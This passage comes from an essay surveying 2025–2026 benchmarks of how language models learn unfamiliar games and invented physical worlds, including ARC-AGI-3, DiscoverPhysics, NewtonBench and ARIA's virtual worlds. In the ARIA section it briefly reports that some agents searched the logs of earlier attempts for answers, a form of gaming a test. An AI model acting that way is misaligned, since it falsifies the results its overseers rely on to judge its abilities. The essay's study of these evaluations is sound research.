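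None of these tests shows what the model was trained on beforehand. A model trained on thousands of similar games could start at 40 per cent and reach 60 after one episode. These scores would show that it plays such games well, but not how it would cope with a game unlike any of them.

### Is practice on similar games cheating?

The Foundation wants its official leaderboard to discount such practice as far as possible. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. The first is preparing a system with knowledge of the published games, which can produce a perfect score on them. The Foundation showed this by releasing a program that wins every public game by replaying human moves. The second is preparing a system for this type of game in general, by training it on large numbers of similar artificial games or building suitable strategies into its harness. According to the Foundation, the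 score then measures how much human intelligence went into the preparation. This follows from Chollet's argument that developers can produce skill at a given task with enough training data.

But no player starts without experience. The members of the public who tested the games in San Francisco were new to them, but they had handled objects all their lives, and many had presumably played video games. Harlow's monkeys and the small transformers in Russin's experiments learned new problems quickly only after long practice on similar ones. A ban on related practice would exclude the process that can make a network learn quickly.

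The Foundation's own competitions have also allowed contestants to prepare for the type of puzzle being tested. ARC-AGI-2 came with public training puzzles meant to teach the format and the basic concepts, and the 2025 winner, NVARC, relied heavily on artificial puzzles. Contestants were trying to solve a known type of puzzle cheaply with open methods, so preparing for that type was part of the task. The leaderboard for commercial models, by contrast, is meant to show how they handle problems their developers didn't prepare them for.

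Whether practice is legitimate depends on what someone claims from the result. A company that needs a model to play grid games has good reason to train it on grid games, provided that it tests the model on new ones. A claim that the model can adjust to radically new environments needs a test further from anything the model has practised. Suppose practice on a million grid games raises the first-exposure score on new grid games from 10 to 40 per cent. The tester can also compare the model's scores before and after this practice on something quite different, such as an invented chemistry that it explores through written commands. If the chemistry score rises too, the practice has taught the model something general, perhaps how to run informative experiments; if it doesn't, the model has mostly learned about grid games.

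Nguyen and Trinh found with their artificial ARC puzzles that the benefits of practice can be surprisingly narrow. Amodei expects varied practice to produce general ability, and the comparison between grid games and invented chemistry would test this directly. Developers are best placed to run it, because they know what each model has practised and have the weights from before and after that practice. Outside testers usually have to guess how far their new game is from the training data. This gets harder over time, because the Foundation has published 25 of its games, and any base model pretrained from now on may learn from them and from what people write about them.

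## Can a model with fixed weights learn a game it has never seen?

The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and keeps 110 more secret. In March 2026 the best commercial models scored below 1 per cent on secret games. By late November five commercial models had scored above 97 per cent, with their weights fixed while they played. Much of the rise came from better models, but a large part came from software that let a model keep its earlier reasoning.

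### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A language model receives this grid as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The game then returns a new picture, or a short series of them if something moved across the screen. No text explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the Foundation's standard harness, the prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

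Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and random play sometimes wins it. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. The Foundation checked that a program making a million random moves could not beat any of the later levels.

The 25 public games demonstrate the format. The hidden games include a semi-private set of 55 for commercial models and a fully private set of 55 for the offline competition. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden games are much harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. Scores on public and hidden games are therefore not comparable.

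### One game, from first key press to plan

One of the public games, known only by its code, cd82, contains a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains the solution, which takes four kinds of work:

1. Exploration. The player tries the keys and compares the pictures before and after. One key rotates the container, and another dips it in paint.
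2. Modelling. The player combines these effects into a rule. The direction in which the container points decides which side gets the new colour.
3. Goal-finding. Nothing marks the pattern in the corner as a target. The player has to guess that the painted container should match it, and finds out by finishing a level.
4. Planning. The player works out which way to turn the container before each dip, and in what order, so that the result matches the target.

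Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished all six levels. Two of the others never got past the second level.

Claude Opus 4.7, a model from spring 2026, explored quickly. By its fourth move it had identified the key that rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed the other key apply paint. But it never combined these findings, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went wrong earlier, because it mistook cd82 for a falling-sand game or for Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player floods a board with a single colour.

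### What a score of 100 per cent means

A player's score on a level depends on how many moves it took, compared with a human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the baseline number of moves and a is the player's. Someone who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and someone who needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The cap of 115 per cent prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132 per cent, but the text puts the maximum at 115.)

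Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A player who finishes the first three levels at the baseline pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 per cent. A player who takes twice as many moves on each of those levels scores only 7 per cent. The total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so efficiency on the early levels can't make up for missing the later ones. To save money, the Foundation stops a model that has made five times the human median number of moves on a level, since finishing at that point would earn just 4 per cent for the level.

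The baseline comes from nearly 500 members of the public who tried the games in San Francisco and earned $5 for each one they completed. The Foundation first used the second-best player on each level. In April 2026 it switched to the median of those who finished the level, because one lucky run could distort the old figure. The new rules, including the higher cap, raised scores by about half a percentage point.

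The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people from a panel of about ten finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the counts for the public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

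A total score of 100 per cent therefore means finishing every level at the typical pace of the people who finished it. Most people score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the Foundation's game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low estimate, but the Foundation's own counts make it plausible. Some of the testers who gave up might have finished if they had been given more time or offered more money.

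### How the early models got stuck

When the benchmark opened in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.4, GPT-5.4 with 0.2 and Grok 4.20 with 0.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The Foundation then reviewed 160 replays of these two models playing the public games to find out why they scored so low.

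Most often, the models noticed what a move did but failed to turn it into a rule for the whole game, as Opus did in cd82. They also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The analysis also found models confusing games with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several others. Dubey's players made the same kind of mistake when they headed straight for the princess.

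Winning a level didn't always help either. In ka59, Opus wrongly thought that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough for Opus to win it in 37 moves. The win gave Opus evidence for the false rule. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus settled on a theory early and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25 it recognised that movements were mirrored, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi.

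These diagnoses are somewhat uncertain. AI tools read the replays first, and people checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the Foundation used a separate mode that asked it to describe its reasoning. Some of what looked like poor reasoning may also have been poor memory.

### The same weights with a better memory

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI's developers because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. When they read its attempts, they found much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

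Before each move, Sol reasons at length in private. The standard harness threw this reasoning away after every move and kept only the visible reply. Sol could see its past key presses and brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 pictures fit. A single late level can take a person 50 moves. By then the history no longer included the early key presses that had shown what the keys do.

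OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning in the history and replaced truncation with compaction, so that Sol continued from a summary of the older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. With the new settings, Sol also solved all six levels of the game that OpenAI shows on video, in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

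This is some of the clearest evidence on how a frozen model learns a game. The weights and the games were the same in both runs, so the improvement must have come from the context. The context also explains why the model used fewer tokens, since a model that can read its earlier conclusions doesn't have to derive them again. Sol may have seen some of the public games in training, but it would have had that advantage in both runs. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

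The Foundation replied that its official scores use one standard setup, with no provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison between companies fair (as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). A common harness is useful for ranking models, but if it discards a model's reasoning, its scores are a poor measure of how well the model can learn.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the Foundation, which has no stake in OpenAI's ranking, tested it both ways on the hidden, semi-private games and found the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. These best scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, but at the same "high" setting the scores were 54.8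 and 99.9 per cent. On games solved with both harnesses, the runs with the adapter were 3.66 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent on "none" but only 17.5 per cent on "low". The Foundation doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

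### The scores by December 2026

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one figure for each model without naming the harness, but the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports. The other two November figures in the last column are probably adapter scores too.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
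|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not reported | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July, which NVIDIA (2026) uses as the model's baseline. The standard harness column is the fairest measure of how much the models themselves improved, and its best score rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in eight months. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but that comparison mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory.

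Smaller models are still far behind. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 per cent on the games and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8 per cent. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6 per cent. Yet Inkling solved 82 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and DeepSeek's model 78 per cent, so skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the games. The puzzles come with worked examples of the rule, whereas in the games a player has to decide what to try and guess the aim.

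In the offline competition, people build systems around models they run themselves. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56 per cent on the fully private games, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in August 2025, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58 per cent. Its entry in that contest was a small network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which moves would change the picture.

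For a mid-year prize in June 2026, Tufa Labs instead used a language model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion weights. The model wrote and ran Python code to examine the board and choose its moves. The harness dropped old messages to save space, as the Foundation's did, but the entry still finished ahead of two others that only asked a model for its next moves. ARC Prize reports the team's surprising finding that the model played worse with hand-built tools than with tools it improvised itself.

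### Writing the rules down as a program

Several harnesses go beyond preserving a model's reasoning by having it write the rules of the game as a computer program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which coloured cells form objects and which properties of those objects matter. It then writes code that predicts the next picture from the current one and the chosen move. The harness checks these predictions against the recorded history. The model revises the code until they match, then uses it to plan.

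In cd82, such a program would specify which side of the container changes colour for each direction. Opus 4.7 could overlook the link between rotating and dipping because nothing forced it to predict the result of both. A program has to predict a result for every combination, so a missing link leads to a wrong prediction. Planning also takes far fewer real moves. Five keys allow nearly 10 million sequences of ten presses. The program can try many of them in simulation, and the score counts only the moves made in the real game.

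Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The team reported these scores itself. It used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This raises scores even if the second attempt uses the same model. A model that is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game averages 75 on one attempt, but 82.5 under this rule. Luck of this kind can't explain most of Sol's improvement, though, since the model had scored 13.3 per cent on the same games with the standard harness.

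Other designs reached similar scores in July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Sergey Rodionov's baseline1, in which a coding agent builds and checks a Python model of the game, at 99.0 per cent for $400. An agent called Retrodict scored 99.9 per cent for $654. It must check that a hypothesis reproduces everything recorded so far before it uses a real move on it. In May, OpenClaw, an agent with only general tools (a memory and the ability to run code), had scored 5.2 per cent. These systems used different models at different dates, so the differences between their scores don't measure how much each design helped.

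Rodionov compared four agent designs more directly and found that a stronger model needed less scaffolding. Later results fit this finding. In July, Sol needed a harness like Schema to get above 90 per cent on the public games. Two months later, Astra solved the harder semi-private games with little more than a reliable memory. An agent system can still help a strong model. NVIDIA reports 100 per cent on the public games for Claude Opus 5 inside its AVO system, but the model's 30 per cent baseline comes from different test conditions, so the difference between the scores doesn't show how much AVO contributed.

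Public scores also need caution, because the Foundation's program that replays human moves can win every public game. Gains can also vary between games. The Duke harness, which lets a model search its complete history with code, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of tr87 but left it at zero on bp35. People also found bp35 harder. Half of those who tried tr87 finished it, compared with one in seven for bp35. Searching the history can't help much if the player never makes the moves that would reveal the rules.

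One community entry carried learned weights from game to game. It scored 63.1 per cent in May and cost $4,788. That was better than most entries at the time but well below frozen models' scores two months later. One entry is too little evidence to tell whether weight updates would help, but the frozen models' scores show that a system can solve these games without them.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

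Astra's notes look like a private shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is an ordered plan in which 8 and 10 are the numbers of two colours. Another note listed the screen coordinates of the control for each operation. In wa30, a note recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

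Such notes describe a picture of 4,096 cells in a few dozen characters, keeping only what affects the next moves. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's denser and more precise. In the spring, by contrast, GPT-5.5 had ideas about the rules but couldn't turn them into a plan. The standard harness also kept Astra's notes, so good notes alone were not enough for a perfect score.

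With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. The Foundation found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because it assumed a machine would have to explore much more before it understood a game.

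Astra learned from less experience than people did, but the score doesn't account for thinking. A person gets about 20 minutes and no notepad, while Astra can reason for as long as its budget allows and reread its notes. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted.

In a separate test, the Foundation let Astra run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. This process recognisably involved Langley's monitoring, diagnosis and repair, although Astra's weights never changed.

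### What a perfect score leaves open

The semi-private games were secret, so Astra had to learn the rules of each one from its context. The result is therefore strong evidence that a frozen model can learn an unfamiliar game. The general skill of exploring and testing rules came from training, and outsiders don't know how many similar games that training included.

The games are also deterministic. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a single press can rule out a false explanation for good. Suppose instead that a button moves a figure in one direction 70 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. A player who starts with no idea which direction is more likely needs about 15 presses, on average, to be 99 per cent sure. A model that draws its conclusions from the first observation would do well in ARC-AGI-3 but badly in a game like this.

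Every game also has a fixed goal, and finishing a level confirms that the player has found it. A chemist who studies an unknown substance gets no such confirmation and may not know which result would count as success. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. It plans its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. According to Faisal, the test is meant to require new ideas as well as the use of known ones.

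The design also limits how strange the games can be, because they rely on core knowledge and people had to be able to solve them. On the scale of novelty used for language models, most of the games involve new rules for familiar kinds of object. Astra's shorthand worked because the world in s5i5 consisted of a few mechanisms with lengths and positions. A player could not write such notes until it had found out what objects and quantities its world contained.

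## Can a model work out a world whose laws or concepts it has never met?

A player of s5i5 can see every mechanism it has to control, but scientists often have to explain their observations by something they can't see, as astronomers did when they inferred dark matter from the motion of stars and galaxies. Since 2025, several research groups have put language models in simulated worlds with invented laws, where remembered textbook answers are usually wrong. Some of these worlds also contain hidden objects.

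### Twenty-two invented worlds

For *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds in which particles move on a flat surface. In one world, attraction weakens unusually fast with distance. In another, a constant drift pushes everything in the same direction, and in a third, some of the particles that attract the others are invisible.

The prompt warns the model that the laws may differ from ours but doesn't say how. The model then works in rounds:

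1. It chooses where to put its test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them.
2. A simulator returns their positions and velocities, with 5 per cent noise in the positions.
3. The model can propose a formula and have a program fit the constants to the data so far.
4. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that predicts how particles move.

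The model passes if its function's squared error on new trajectories is below 10 per cent of the variance in the particles' positions and its explanation scores at least 9 out of 10 on the researchers' rubric. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation.

The team tested eleven models and gave each five attempts at every world. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4 per cent of its attempts and half the worlds at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of attempts and 36.4 per cent of worlds, while its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed only 0.9 per cent of attempts. No open model passed more than 9.1 per cent of the worlds.

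Opus's score of 50 per cent is generous, because a world counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Opus succeeded in 26.4 per cent of individual attempts. If every world had been equally hard for it, five attempts at that rate would have solved about 78 per cent of them. It solved only 50 per cent, so some worlds were much harder for it than others.

The models ran at their default reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have raised these scores. The DiscoverPhysics website invites submissions of newer models, but in late May it still covered only the original eleven. The successors of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the May results are a better guide to how models fail than to what the best models can do in December.

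### A force that reverses

One of the worlds has a fixed particle at the centre and a movable probe. The probe's acceleration away from the centre is

a = −0.8 (p₁/p₂) cos(πt/2) / r,

where p₁ is the strength of the source, p₂ is the probe's resistance to being moved, r is the distance between them and t is the time. A negative value means attraction. At t = 0.1 the attraction has 99 per cent of its full strength. At t = 1 it is zero, at t = 2 it has become an equally strong repulsion, and at t = 4 the cycle starts again.

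Wiemann and colleagues describe two attempts by Opus 4.7 that differed only in the random seed. Both began with measurements at a wide range of positions and times. In the first attempt, the probes' velocities went up and down, so Opus took measurements over much longer periods and concluded from them that the force itself depended on time. It fitted a formula, checked the fit and submitted the right law after four rounds.

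In the second attempt, Opus looked at the early part of each path and guessed a constant attraction proportional to 1/r. It then asked for measurements at very short times. When an attempt to fit the formula failed with an error, Opus measured at even shorter times, became more confident and submitted the wrong law in the fifth round, with eleven rounds unused. The later measurements all agreed with its theory because, at such short times, the true, changing force is almost the same as a constant one.

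### Why the strongest models failed

To find out what went wrong more generally, the team took 50 attempts by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in which the predictions were too inaccurate. Opus 4.7 read the transcripts and assigned each failure one main cause. The counts are approximate, because many attempts had more than one cause and Opus 4.7 may be biased when judging its own mistakes.

- In 15 attempts, the model never properly considered the right kind of law.
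- In another 15, the main fault was in the program. Some programs broke down when particles came very close together, and others didn't match the model's own explanation.
- In 9, the experiments could not distinguish between rival theories. Eight of these were by Opus.
- In the other 11, the model dismissed a real effect as noise, ignored signs of a bad fit or stopped too early.

The first group includes the worlds with hidden structure. In the dark-matter world, 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones attract the probes. Neither model proposed invisible particles in any of its five attempts. In one attempt, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Another world has 30 particles of three kinds, which the models can't tell apart by looking. Two kinds attract with different strengths and the third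 repels. All ten attempts ended with a law that gave every particle the same strength, although in two of them Opus had worked out separate strengths and then discarded them as overfitting.

Both models must have read a great deal about dark matter and about particles with different charges, but they either didn't apply these concepts when they were needed to explain the data, or applied them and then lost confidence in them. This may be easier to fix than the lack of a suitable concept. A prompt or a harness could require the model to list possible hidden causes whenever a measurement disagrees with its theory by a factor as large as 6.7.

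The models also differed in how much they gained from choosing their own experiments. When the simulator placed the probes at random instead, Opus and GPT-5.5 did worse, but the open models did about the same as when they chose. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds while its predictions kept getting better, which suggests that it settled on a type of law early and spent the remaining rounds adjusting it.

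### Familiar laws with altered formulas

The same habit appeared in an earlier test with smaller changes to physics. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) created 108 new laws by altering the formulas of 12 known ones, for instance by replacing a sum with a product or a square with a cube. The model sets the inputs of a simulated experiment, reads the outputs and has to find the formula. In the harder versions, the altered law is one of several equations in a larger system, and the model is given the others.

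GPT-5, released in August 2025, found 90 per cent of the easiest laws in isolation, but only 40 per cent of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. It averaged 75.9 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek's two models allow a cleaner comparison, because both come from the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 found 8.9 per cent of the laws, and DeepSeek-R1, which has further training in reasoning, found 43.4 per cent. Weight updates had evidently made the model better at learning from its context, as they did for the models that learned to use a dictionary and a grammar.

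Even slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. A tool for running code helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones worse, because they started fitting constants to a plausible formula before they had explored enough. By May 2026, noise was less of an obstacle, at least for one model. In the *DiscoverPhysics* world with a constant drift, Opus 4.7 gave good explanations even with 50 per cent noise. It detected that identical experiments gave different results and planned repeated runs to average out the noise.

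### Slipping back to ordinary physics

In both tests, the model works with numbers and formulas. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) instead described worlds in everyday language and did not let the models run experiments. Each model received 10 to 12 observations of a world and had to find rules that explained them, restate the rules precisely, predict new cases and review its own work. Each stage ran in a new session, where the model could read only its earlier answers. The prompts banned words such as "mass", "friction" and "energy" to stop the model from reciting textbook physics.

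The first world replaces Newton's F = ma with F = mv, so force determines speed instead of acceleration. A pulled block reaches full speed instantly and stops as soon as the pulling stops. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, called Decay World, a pendulum's swing, a cup's warmth, a top's spin and the radius of an orbit all decrease by 1 per cent a second, without friction or any other cause.

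Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five trials in every world. Together they passed 6 of the 15 trials in the first world, 6 in the second and none in the third.

Gemini's failures are the clearest cases of a model relying too heavily on prior knowledge. In four of its five trials in the first world, it inferred ordinary physics from the observations. It also applied Newton's ideas to Aristotle's world. GPT-5.5 got the physics of the first world right every time, and three of its trials failed only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Counting just the physics, the three models passed 9 of 15 trials.

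In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction and 37 had the right size. When the models got the size wrong, they had typically assumed that energy was what decayed and calculated everything else from it. The energy of a weight on a spring is proportional to the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the swing would shrink by only about half a per cent a second. After 100 seconds, a 10-centimetre swing would be down to 6.1 centimetres, but the correct answer in Decay World is 3.7.

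The score of zero makes the models look worse than these predictions do, because a trial failed if any stage or any single prediction was wrong. If each numerical prediction has a 62 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a model gets all four in a trial right only about 15 per cent of the time. Decay World keeps gravity and the rest of ordinary mechanics, so a model has to decide which familiar relations still hold, and some of the mistakes are understandable. The marking was also strict in Aristotle's world, where Zhang failed one trial because Opus predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum instead of saying, as Aristotle did, that a vacuum is impossible. It is hard to see how a model could learn that from watching carts and stones.

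The model's self-reviews were poor in all three worlds. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained a content error, the model reported finding none.

### Five worlds with secret rules

ARIA, a British government research funder, has tried less familiar subjects. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a harness ARIA built that divides the work among several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, one chooses among them, one runs the instruments and one condenses the records when they grow too long. Albert can work for up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, which ARIA keeps secret so they don't end up in training data.

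GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every causal relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Newer models did much better than those of 2025.

The scoring favours the models because ARIA counts the best of three runs and doesn't deduct points for wrong guesses about the rules. Some early runs were also invalid because the agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to find the answers there. ARIA later blocked access to the logs. Since the rules are secret, outsiders can't judge how strange they are or why the models missed some of them.

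The table places the four tests on the scale of novelty for language models.

| Test | What is new | Known causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| *NewtonBench* | New rules for familiar quantities | Noise, and fitting a formula too early |
| *DiscoverPhysics* | New rules, sometimes with hidden objects that known concepts can describe | Overlooking hidden structure, uninformative experiments, faulty code |
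| Zhang's parallel worlds | New rules for familiar objects | Returning to ordinary physics |
| ARIA's virtual worlds | Rules unlike Earth's, otherwise secret | Not reported |

A model can fail any of these tests because it keeps assuming familiar physics, chooses poor experiments or overlooks a known concept. The three tests with published rules require only concepts that physicists already have. To test how a model performs without a concept, researchers need a concept that they know but the model doesn't.

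### A model that has never heard of computers

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came close to this by training a model, talkie, only on English text published before 1931. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases, so it should know nothing about digital computers. They also trained a twin, with the same design and amount of computing, on modern web text, which includes computer code.

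Both models, along with smaller pairs of the same kind, took a standard Python programming test. Each prompt contained a few working Python functions as examples, then the start of a new function for the model to complete. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than the web models, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer from the old-text models was either a one-line program, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

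The best of these answers was a response to a prompt containing a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, and it may. But the prompt already contained the rest of the answer, which induction heads could copy. The model also had 100 attempts, and a model with a 1 per cent chance of making the right change on each would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time.

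The failures are just as hard to interpret. GPT-3 had 13 times as many weights as talkie, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on about 140 times as many tokens. Much of talkie's training text also came from error-filled scans. In the team's experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions got only 30 per cent as much out of its training as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. The twin does better than talkie even on many questions that someone in 1930 could have answered, so the missing concept of a computer can explain only part of the gap in programming.

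If a future model of this kind succeeds, the main worry will be that newer text leaked into its training data. The team filtered out newer documents, but some with wrong dates or modern footnotes got through, so talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. If one did, sceptics would want to know whether even one modern introduction to an old physics book had got into its training data.

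A larger model would make failures more informative. In April, the team said it was training a GPT-3-level model and hoped to release it in the summer, and the same plan was still on its website in mid-September. *Chronologic* (2026), a September study of how well models represent the past, tested the versions with 13 billion weights. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the ones that solved half the worlds in *DiscoverPhysics*.

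### A language from one book

Researchers can also test models on languages that hardly appear on the internet, since models haven't learned them. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. They gave models a grammar of the language, a word list and a set of translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation out of 100 by how closely its letters matched a reference translation. The best model of the time scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

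In 2024, Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. A small translation program fine-tuned on those sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book. The original result had looked like evidence that a model could read the rules of a language and apply them, but you can't tell from a good score what a model learned from. The models tested are now old, and a current one may make better use of the explanations. Most of Kalamang's concepts were also already familiar, since the language has nouns and verbs and its speakers fish and cook.

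### How non-human can a human-made test be?

In all these tests, people either wrote the laws or chose how to produce them. *DiscoverPhysics* takes many of its ideas from real or proposed physics, including dark matter, extra dimensions and the ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists thought filled all space. Wiemann and colleagues themselves describe the worlds as unusual but not genuinely novel. ARIA has a related worry that the results may favour language models if language models help to build the environments.

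The interface in *DiscoverPhysics* helps a model more than it seems to. It lists particles with their positions, velocities and times, so the model doesn't have to discover that its world contains separate objects in space. Human scientists also inherit the ideas of objects and space, partly from evolution. A creature with other senses might divide the same world up differently. None of the tests gives a model raw readings and leaves it to work out what the objects are, as a model with the new senses at the far end of the scale would have to do.

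Scoring can also tie a test to human concepts. In one *DiscoverPhysics* world, an open Qwen model proposed an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because the rubric described the force using a fractional Laplacian, a mathematical rule for how a field spreads from its source. On a flat surface, one version of that rule produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The Qwen model had probably found the right law and lost marks for describing it in other terms. The judge doesn't always require the rubric's terms, and it gave Opus full marks for describing an outward push that grows with distance, although Opus didn't call it "Hubble flow" as the rubric did.

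One alternative is to generate the laws at random and score only the model's predictions. The model could then use any concepts, including some that no person has thought of. But many random laws would be too complicated for anyone to discover, and we would learn nothing about the model from its failure on those. ARC-AGI-3 avoided this problem by testing its games on people. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues) instead proves that a solver could work out its laws from the available experiments. Such a proof doesn't depend on what people find intuitive.

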